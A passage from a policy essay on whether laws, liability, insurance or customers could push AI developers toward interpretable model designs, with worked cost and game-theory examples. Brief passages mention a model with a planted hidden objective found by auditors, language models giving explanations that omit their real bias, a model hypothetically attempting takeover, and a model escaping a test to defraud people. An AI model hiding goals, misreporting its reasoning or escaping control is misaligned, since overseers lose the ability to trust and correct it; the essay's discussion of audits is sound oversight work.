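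CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to complex algorithms. In the bureau's view, a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation itself still requires specific reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

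This duty has affected how at least one company builds its models. The credit bureau Equifax designed a neural network called NeuroDecision so that an improvement in a factor, such as fewer missed payments, can't lower the score. One way to guarantee this is to arrange the inputs so that higher is always better and forbid negative weights. When an input rises, no neuron's sum or ReLU output can fall, so the score can't fall either. Such a network is a small verifiable architecture, and the legal duty to explain decisions helped create demand for it. Some lenders instead keep an unrestricted model and calculate the reasons for a decision afterward, which the rule also allows.

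Credit scoring is an unusually easy case for a restricted model, for the same reasons as Rudin's example of predicting arrests.

### The EU's transparency article

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in credit, hiring, education and law enforcement. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires a design that is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer.

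A strict reading of those words could rule out a large dense network. *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act supports that reading, since it says the aim is for deployers to understand how the system works. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law, and the article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but must include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". A provider could plausibly comply with a dense network, a good manual and a list of influential factors.

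Companies have not yet had to meet the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the EU postponed the duties for most stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The EU created the legal duty before those standards were ready, whereas MISRA C gave engineers a list of checkable rules years before a car safety standard referred to it. So far, the EU duty has mainly made companies prepare paperwork and ask for more time.

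The transition rules also favor existing designs. A company that lawfully sold a type of system before the deadline can keep selling that type without the new duties until it significantly changes the design, at which point the full duties apply. Replacing a dense network with an analyzable one would presumably count as a significant change, so a company that made the switch would face more obligations than one that left its system alone.

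### Aviation guidance

Aviation regulators already expect detailed evidence about software, and they have tried to extend this requirement to machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist or work alongside a crew and stop learning before they enter service. It says a company should define the conditions in which the network has to work, show that its training data cover them, and show that the finished network performs well on new data from the same conditions. EASA treats explanations for engineers and accident investigators separately from explanations for pilots, who need something short enough to use in flight.

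EASA anticipates that people may not always be able to understand a neural network well enough, and it allows companies to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a monitor and a backup. The guidance therefore encourages these wrappers as well as better explanations. EASA hasn't required a restricted type of network, even though the aviation industry restricts programming languages. The guidance's practical effect has been on documentation and testing. For example, the Swiss company Daedalean worked with EASA on how to assure a neural network that helps pilots find the runway.

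### Calls to make advanced AI explainable or provably safe

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, proposed that people should be able to ask why an AI system chose one answer over another. He also admitted that explainability was "one of the thorniest and most technically complicated issues we face".

Language models can explain their answers when asked, but the explanation may leave out the real cause. TIME describes an experiment in which researchers told two models that a Christian and a Muslim had fled the scene of a bombing, then asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to blame the Muslim, and their explanations didn't mention social bias. Explanations like these would satisfy a law that required models only to explain their answers in words.

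Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, told TIME that a general rule would either stifle innovation or become like the EU's privacy law, which Hooker described as stated but not enforced. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was more optimistic and wanted Congress to demand explainability while leaving the method to developers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues take a position closer to Hooker's in the Stanford essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They object that the most advanced systems are hard to explain with existing methods, that experts disagree about the methods, and that requiring explanations may make models less accurate. Congress has not enacted a general rule.

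Another proposal presents explainability as an alternative to pausing AI development. Testers would change one feature of an input at a time and record when the model's answer changes, rather than ask the model for its reasons. If a model calls a plant in a photo a bush, they could make the plant look taller and see whether the model then calls it a tree. Separate, well-tested AI systems would choose which features to change, since a list of individual pixels would be useless to a reader.

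The method is much harder to apply to a question such as whether the model plans to take over the world, because the answer may depend on what the model believes about its chances, which the question doesn't specify. Testers might alter that belief inside the model, but a model that suddenly "believed" it could succeed might try. The proposal's author hoped that explanations would be harder to produce for systems that think in inhuman concepts, so that the rule would slow these riskier designs most. But he gave the proposal only a lukewarm endorsement, expecting any such law to be either too broad or full of loopholes.

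In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to be sure of controlling very powerful AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by people. AI would extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and search for a proof that the code meets the requirements. People would need to trust only the small program that checks the proof, and computer chips could block code that lacks one.

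Part of this plan looks more realistic than it did in 2023, because AI systems now write long proofs that Lean accepts. But nobody has turned a general-purpose language model into readable code, and the plan still needs an exact statement of what the AI must not do. No frontier model today could meet a law that required proof that it won't do those things.

### What frontier AI laws and accords require

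The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 require far less. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the main US ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A similar Illinois bill, SB 315, adds outside audits.

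The EU has a binding law for general-purpose models and, as CSET explains, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with it. The code's central commitment, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), is to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks "are deemed acceptable". The code comes closer than the US laws to mentioning analyzability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes quantitative safety guarantees and more transparent chains of thought among its examples of possible safety measures, but developers may choose others.

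The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which has been in committee since July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would make the largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh that risk (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The organization wouldn't have to prove anything mathematically about the network.

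Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion and might cause a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if

p × $10 trillion < $500 billion,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, so p has to be below 5 percent. An assessor who puts p at 1 percent would approve the model, and one who puts it at 10 percent would not. A better understanding of the model might narrow that disagreement, but the definition doesn't ask for it.

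The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. The summary doesn't mention any duty to make models interpretable. It says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, outside verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

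Other federal bills are narrower. One would make developers disclose how they train and evaluate large models (Alston & Bird, 2026). A bill from Rep. George Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask for companies' internal figures on how much AI is contributing to AI development. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release (Biometric Update).

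Anthropic has moved toward stricter rules. In its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, it had asked mainly for published safety plans and test results. In June 2026 it proposed regular outside evaluation and, as one option, an agency that could stop a developer's further releases if its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. Quartz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines.

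The comparison with aircraft is incomplete, because aviation standards also cover how engineers write the software. Anthropic (2026) mentions model architecture only as an example of what evaluators should keep secret. It recommends memory-safe languages for important software and research into formal verification to defend computer systems against attack, but it proposes nothing comparable for the AI models themselves.

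The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Under it, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Main demand | Who judges the model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State law | Published safety framework and reports | Mostly the developer |
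| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | Release only if risk is acceptable | The developer, with EU supervision |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private organizations |
| Anthropic's framework | Company's proposal | Tests, risk reports and outside review | The developer and an outside evaluator |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors | Not yet settled in detail |

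None of these proposals restricts a model's architecture or sets a minimum level of interpretability. Most require disclosure, a process or a judgment about risk, and a developer can meet those requirements with any kind of network.

Some of these measures might discourage analyzable designs by accident. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an analyzable model needs ten times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, the law could cover the analyzable model but not the dense one. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the threshold on capability. Anthropic suggests considering that because dangerous models may come to need less computation.

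### Writing a rule about the design

A legislature that wanted analyzable models could prescribe their structure. It might require that at least 99 percent of the weights be zero, or that most of the output come from named concepts. An auditor could count the zeros by running a short program on the model's file, and the model couldn't change the count by behaving differently during the audit, as it might change the results of a behavioral test.

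The trouble is that a developer can satisfy the wording without making the model easier to understand. Suppose a law requires named concepts to account for 90 percent of every output score, as they nearly do in Steerling-8B. Take a network whose final state has two numbers, a and b. The developer names the first "finance" and the second "risk". Since

(a, b) = a × (1, 0) + b × (0, 1),

these two "concepts" account for 100 percent of every score, whatever the numbers really represent. The same trick works with thousands of numbers. To prevent it, the regulator would have to test whether the names are accurate, and a count can't do that.

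A strict rule on zeros would be harder to evade, but it would probably ban every current frontier model, including mixture-of-experts models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse replacements would take at least 100 times the computation. A looser rule that left current models legal would do little to change them.

Fines alone wouldn't make developers comply. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is at most $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year. In the earlier example of a $2.1 billion training run, a tenfold multiplier added $19 billion. A developer could pay the maximum fine for one violation for 50 years and still save money. A rule about architecture would need a court or an agency that could stop a model's release.

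A law that named a particular structure would also need frequent revision. Researchers have tested the designs described earlier only on models far smaller than frontier models, and a better design may appear next year. Without revision, developers might have to keep using the named structure after researchers had moved on, much as some software projects may still enforce MISRA's old single-exit rule.

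### Writing a rule about results

A performance threshold would let developers choose any architecture as long as people could find out certain things about the model. For instance, an auditor could train copies of the model with hidden faults, such as a tendency to sabotage one kind of code, and see how many an investigating team finds. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed couldn't see the model's weights or training data.

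This measures understanding more directly than counting zeros, but the results are noisy. Suppose the law requires a team to find 90 percent of planted faults, and the team's true success rate is only 80 percent. In a test with 20 faults, it would find the required 18 or more by luck about 21 percent of the time. If the developer can hire three evaluators for separate tests and publish only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 50 percent. Anthropic's framework warns about such "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

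Developers could also prepare for the kinds of fault that auditors usually plant, so auditors would have to keep changing the test. A fault planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a good score wouldn't establish that the team can find accidental faults. Auditors would also need enough access and computing power to alter a frontier model.

It isn't obvious who should do this work. Guha and colleagues wrote that no US agency was well placed to audit AI, and that private auditors' independence and accuracy are notoriously difficult to ensure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier labs. That seems right for planted faults, since a public team could keep its methods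 secret and wouldn't depend on the developers for its next contract.

The effect on current models depends on where the law sets the threshold. A regulator could initially set it near what the best post-hoc tools achieve on dense models, then raise it as methods improve. Analyzable architectures would then become necessary only if they gave investigators a real advantage.

A rule that demanded proof would be much less flexible. If the law required proof of harmlessness, every frontier model would fail, because nobody can write a specification for it. If developers could choose the property, they could all pass with a trivial one, such as correct formatting, which a model can satisfy while giving instructions for making a weapon. Lawmakers would have to name specific properties, such as that an agent can't send money without approval, and those mostly concern the software around the model.

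### Writing a duty to justify

Lawmakers could also let developers use dense models but make them explain why, much as MISRA C makes engineers justify deviations.

For a frontier model, the developer might have to identify the dangerous behaviors it can't rule out, describe how it investigated them, and justify not using a more analyzable design. To support that justification, the developer could train a restricted design and an ordinary one at several small budgets before a large run and publish the compute multiplier. If the largest restricted trial took a thousandth of the computation of a $2.1 billion run, it would cost about $2 million. The multiplier might not hold at full scale, but hardly anyone outside a few research groups has published one.

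A developer that wanted to keep using dense models could tune the restricted design badly and report a high multiplier. To make this harder, the regulator could let outside researchers submit the restricted design and check the training settings. The written argument would be easier to manipulate than the measurement, because a company can produce hundreds of pages of reassuring analysis and a reviewer who knows the model less well may not notice what is missing.

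This kind of rule wouldn't ban current frontier models unless the reviewer could reject a justification and block the release. Otherwise, it might produce only paperwork. A reviewer who could block releases would need a standard for what counts as a good reason, and early decisions would depend partly on judgment.

The FRONTIER Act could accommodate parts of this approach without naming an architecture. Organizations that apply for a license have to propose the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they will use, and they can lose the license if new technology makes those methods obsolete. An organization could include tests with planted faults. However, the developer chooses and hires the organization, so a demanding organization might lose business to a more lenient one.

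### The case for a mandate and the case against

The best argument for a mandate is that a developer that adopts a restricted design alone would fall behind its rivals. At a multiplier of 10, it could fall about two years behind. If the law imposed the same multiplier on all its rivals, it wouldn't fall behind them. A mandate would also give toolmakers and chip designers a reliable market. Equifax's network suggests that, at least for a narrow task, companies can find a workable restricted design once the law requires them to give reasons.

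This works only where the law applies. A developer in a country without the rule would gain the same two years, and customers elsewhere could use its models. Everyone would also wait longer for any benefits of more capable models. People who think AI is advancing dangerously fast may welcome that delay, but they could argue directly for a slowdown, which wouldn't require ten times as much computation.

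The more serious objection is that nobody has shown that the restricted designs available now prevent the harms lawmakers worry about. Researchers have used weight-sparse models to explain only how small networks do simple tasks, and the features of ParityTransformers detect concepts barely better than those that post-hoc tools find. Guha and colleagues argue that a rule should have a reasonable chance of reducing the harm it targets at a feasible cost. A mandate for any of these designs would fail that test today because it would impose a large, fairly certain cost in return for an unmeasured benefit.

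That objection is much weaker against tests with planted faults and a duty to publish compute multipliers. Both would cost little compared with a frontier run, and neither assumes that analyzable architectures work. They would also provide evidence for a stricter rule. If investigators reliably found dangerous faults in a restricted model but missed them in an equally capable dense one, lawmakers would have a good reason to require the restriction and would know roughly how much it costs.

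## When liability, insurance or customers would pay for analyzability

No current law makes a developer use an analyzable architecture, so the developer would need a financial reason. Adopting one pays if

added training cost + added running cost + profit lost to delay < reduction in expected damages + reduction in insurance premiums + profit from customers who demand analyzability.

Harm to third parties affects a developer's financial case for analyzability only if a court, an insurer or a customer makes the developer pay for it.

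### A 1.1-fold tax and a tenfold tax

This example uses the earlier $2.1 billion training run, which fills one data center for three months, and a model that costs $10 billion to run in the year before its successor replaces it. The rest of the example is hypothetical.

One restricted design adds 2 percent to running costs and needs 1.1 times the training computation, so the developer trains for nine extra days. Another design adds 22 percent to running costs and needs 10 times the computation. The developer rents five data centers for six months to train it, and the model comes out three months late. Each week of delay loses $200 million in profit.

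Suppose also that an ordinary model has a 2 percent chance of costing the developer $50 billion in damages, and that either design halves this chance. Either design would also cut the developer's $30 million insurance bill by a third and bring in $300 million in profit from new customers.

| Billions of dollars | 1.1-fold tax | Tenfold tax |
|---|---|---|
| Added training cost | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| Added running cost | 0.2 | 2.2 |
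| Profit lost to delay | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| **Total cost** | **0.7** | **23.7** |
| Lower expected damages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower premiums | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| New customers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total gain** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

The 1.1-fold design saves barely more than it costs, and that result depends on the expected damages. If the chance of the $50 billion loss were 1 percent instead of 2, the design would lose money. The assumption that the design halves the risk is a guess, because nobody has measured how much any analyzable design reduces such a risk.

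For the tenfold design, the training cost alone is more than 20 times the total gain. Lower damages could make up the difference only if an ordinary model had about a 94 percent chance of costing $50 billion, and a developer that believed this would do better not to release the model. Customers are the only plausible source of that much money. If ordinary models couldn't be sold in a market worth $30 billion a year in profit, even the tenfold design would pay for itself. Aircraft makers are in roughly this position because they can't sell an airliner without certification.

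### Negligence and the safer design

Under US law, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes express this with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm it would remove, and L the size of the harm. For the 1.1-fold design, B is $0.7 billion and P is 1 percent, so the harm would have to exceed about $70 billion. L includes everyone's losses, not just what the developer expects to pay. In practice, juries also look at what the rest of the industry does. Experts in the Toyota case could count violations of a published coding standard, but network architectures have no such standard.

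Many state courts judge design defects by a test from the American Law Institute's 1997 restatement of product liability law. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states also let plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than consumers expect. Courts consider what the alternative design would cost and how well it would work. Someone hurt on a motorcycle can't win by showing that a car is safer, because a car is a different product.

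A developer could say the same about today's analyzable models. A weight-sparse transformer that completes short pieces of Python is no substitute for a frontier model, and a design that puts its maker two years behind is arguably not one either. A design with a 1.1-fold overhead would be much harder to dismiss. So liability might help spread analyzable designs once their overhead is small, but it gives developers little reason to reduce that overhead. It could even discourage the research, since a developer that builds a good restricted model and doesn't sell it has given plaintiffs the alternative design they need. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

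The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have prevented the injury. An interpretable model would have done so only if someone had looked in the right place before release, understood the fault and corrected it. It's far easier to argue that a classifier would have blocked the harmful answer.

### Suits against AI developers

Plaintiffs have mostly asked for safeguards that wouldn't require a new architecture. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming among other things that the chatbot's design was defective. They asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. In another suicide case, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in May 2025. That ruling makes it easier to sue over a chatbot's design,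 but it doesn't make an analyzable network a reasonable alternative design.

Some of the largest liability claims have nothing to do with how a network works. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it would have owed the money even if its models had been analyzable.

Developers have the weakest defense when nobody misused the model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) is skeptical of suing developers, but accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. The attack on Hugging Face a year later came close to that. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and for $100 million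 in computing power to strengthen the community's defenses. OpenAI had not agreed. The full $100 million would be half the added training cost of the 1.1-fold design and about half a percent of the added cost of the tenfold design.

Liability for the worst harms may have little effect on a developer's decisions, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 200 times what Anthropic raised. A developer deciding purely on expected payments would ignore nearly all of a loss that size.

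### The EU's revised product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt it, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence or describe an alternative design.

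The directive also comes closer than US law to making opacity expensive. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption, and an analyzable model might help, for example by showing that the model didn't use the information that supposedly caused the harm. But the directive also offers a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In countries that keep this defense, a developer might prefer a model that nobody understands.

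Courts haven't yet tested these rules on a frontier model. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revision keeps the limitations that made the 1985 directive "largely ineffective". The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers can reward a safer design with lower premiums. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, for example. Many insurers are instead preparing to stop covering AI risk.

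*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that US insurers can add to business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third, which matters most to a company selling AI, excludes bodily injury and property damage from its product liability cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators approved over 80 percent of requests. Insurers that file don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Many existing policies still cover AI because they don't mention it.

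Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but their limits are only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. Anthropic warned investors that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe, according to Zeballos-Roig's (2026) *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Its insurance also didn't pay all of the $1.5 billion settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

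Because so little insurance cover is available, the savings on premiums are also small. In the worked example, even free insurance would offset only a seventh of the 1.1-fold design's added training cost.

Insurance cover is scarce partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. But if the claims can only come all at once, from a defect in a shared model, it will on average pay $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times the reserves to cover a bad year.

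Analyzability would help if it let developers find such defects before release. It would help less with the problem CSIS considers most fundamental, which is that insurers don't know what models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Insurers can't learn any of this by reading a network's weights. Those that do sell AI cover rely on tests of behavior, which a dense model can pass. Munich Re agrees on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the model misses it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires certification, with outside evaluations every quarter.

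The history of cyber insurance is discouraging as well. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than they pushed customers to improve their security. Trout, who works for AIUC, is more hopeful because cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring protections such as multi-factor authentication. Those protections are easy to check, but an insurer would also want evidence that analyzable models lead to fewer claims. There is no claims data yet because almost nobody uses such models commercially.

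### Whether customers pay more

There's little evidence that customers would pay for an analyzable frontier model. Banks have to explain credit decisions, and Equifax designed a restricted neural network for that purpose, but it is a small scoring model. Hospitals buy plenty of AI that nobody can interpret, and the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded research on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. But no published contract seems to show a bank, hospital or military paying extra for a language model because of its architecture.

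Ordinary contracts suggest that most customers care more about capability than about analyzability. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that pays $2 million a year and loses $30 million because of the model's mistakes would recover at most $2 million. CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because they would otherwise have to do without frontier AI. Customers who can't negotiate better terms on damages are unlikely to persuade a developer to change its architecture.

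Customers have done better on copyright. Several developers promise to cover customers who are sued over a model's output, and Sellers notes that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. Developers will apparently take on a risk that customers can identify, at least when paying an occasional claim costs less than changing the product.

If the developer in the example has sales of $40 billion a year, it would have to raise all its prices by about 2 percent to recover the cost of the 1.1-fold design, or by 59 percent for the tenfold one. Few customers would accept the larger increase. If the buyers who want analyzability account for only a tenth of sales and have to cover the whole cost, even the 1.1-fold design raises their prices by 17 percent. Many of them could instead buy a small restricted model for the one task they need to explain, as lenders do, and keep using a dense model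 for everything else.

### Two competing developers

Trout points out that a developer bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors get much of the benefit. An accident at one company could also harm the others, as Three Mile Island harmed other nuclear power companies.

Suppose two firms can each adopt a restricted design that costs $300 million. Each adoption makes an industry-wide backlash less likely, which is worth $200 million to each firm. A firm that adopts alone also loses $200 million in profit to its rival. The table shows each firm's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.

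| | B adopts | B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +100, B +100 | A −300, B +400 |
| **A doesn't adopt** | A +400, B −300 | A 0, B 0 |

A earns more by not adopting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Neither therefore adopts, and both gain nothing, although each would gain $100 million if both adopted. A rule requiring both to adopt would secure that gain, because neither could take the other's customers by refusing. But if the design cost $3 billion, the rule would leave each firm $2.6 billion worse off, and only the benefit to the public could justify it.

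A mutual insurer, which its customers own, might achieve the same result without a law. In this example, each adoption costs $300 million and brings the two firms $400 million in total benefits, so an insurer covering both would have a reason to pay for it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards and pool safety research. For this to work, the largest firms would have to join, but they may prefer to insure themselves.

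Companies don't always behave as the table predicts. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a six-week delay equals a multiplier of about 1.14. So at least one leading developer has accepted a delay as long as a mild interpretability tax would cause, though not to build an analyzable architecture.

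Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants its rivals to slow down too. The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have called on lawmakers and the industry to rein in development (Eastland (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). We would expect this from firms willing to accept a burden if their competitors accept it too. Rules that rein in development could also protect large companies from smaller ones.

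### Other countries and open-weight models

Countries face a similar problem, but no government can bind them all. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Ball sees no current path to a global governance system. China is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026 its government issued guidelines for expanding insurance in priority technologies, including AI, and a state-controlled insurer already covers some copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

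A large market can still influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling there. Suppose the EU required an analyzable design, and the developer in the example earned $3 billion a year in profit there. The developer would accept the 1.1-fold design, but it would leave the EU rather than pay $23.7 billion for the tenfold one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem harder. Their developers often earn nothing from each use, so they can't recover the cost of a restriction by raising prices. Users who want the cheapest capable model can also download a different one. Ball also warns that liability would be especially hard on open developers, because a company that keeps its weights private can always add safeguards that an open developer can't enforce.

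Analyzability could be especially useful in models that users can download. A user can remove a classifier from a downloaded model in minutes, whereas a restriction built into the network is much harder to remove without retraining. Outsiders could also inspect the model without the developer's permission. Most of these benefits would go to people who don't pay the developer.

### Legal protection in exchange for safeguards

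Governments could offer developers legal protection instead of money. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for frontier developers who chose to join, and to audit them once a year. Certified developers couldn't be sued in tort for harm that others cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable if a model escaped from their systems.

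Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks developers likewise shouldn't be held responsible for everything people do with machine intelligence. Critics can answer that AI, unlike a phone company, can write the fraudster's script.

Certification could be worth more to a developer than a safer design. If the whole $1 billion of expected damages in the example came from misuse, halving the risk would save the developer $500 million, but certification would save it the full $1 billion, even if the standards hardly reduced the risk. That money could pay for the 1.1-fold design if the certifying body demanded it. But developers could shop for a lenient certifier, just as they could for an evaluator. Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove protection from every company it had certified. Because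 there are only about five frontier labs, revoking a license could expose much of the industry to liability at once, and officials might hesitate.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of certification and also sponsored the CSIS study. Fathom's model has influenced state legislation. Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026 that gives certification only some weight as evidence in court. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a certified developer isn't liable.

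The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, offers AI developers immunity for errors their models make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. The bill doesn't protect developers who act recklessly. To qualify, a developer must publish both a model card describing the training data, tests and limitations, and the instructions that shape the model's behavior. It must also warn professionals about known failures. A developer that doesn't update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered serious failure can lose its immunity for harm that results.

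| Exchange | What the developer provides | Legal protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Certification and yearly audits | No tort liability for others' misuse | Proposal |
| Connecticut pilot | Certification of a particular use | Weight as evidence in court | Law; licensing starts July 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Certification for a category of risk | Presumption against liability | In committee in August 2026 |
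| RISE Act | Published documents and instructions | Immunity for errors in professional use | In committee; not enacted |

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but that date passed without a vote to enact it. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists only one enacted law, on another subject.

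Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but wrote on X that a company could accept liability and keep its instructions secret (VentureBeat, 2025). He also worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that companies might redact too much. The bill's more basic limitation for analyzability is that a developer can publish every instruction it gave a model without knowing how the network carries them out, so an ordinary dense model would qualify.
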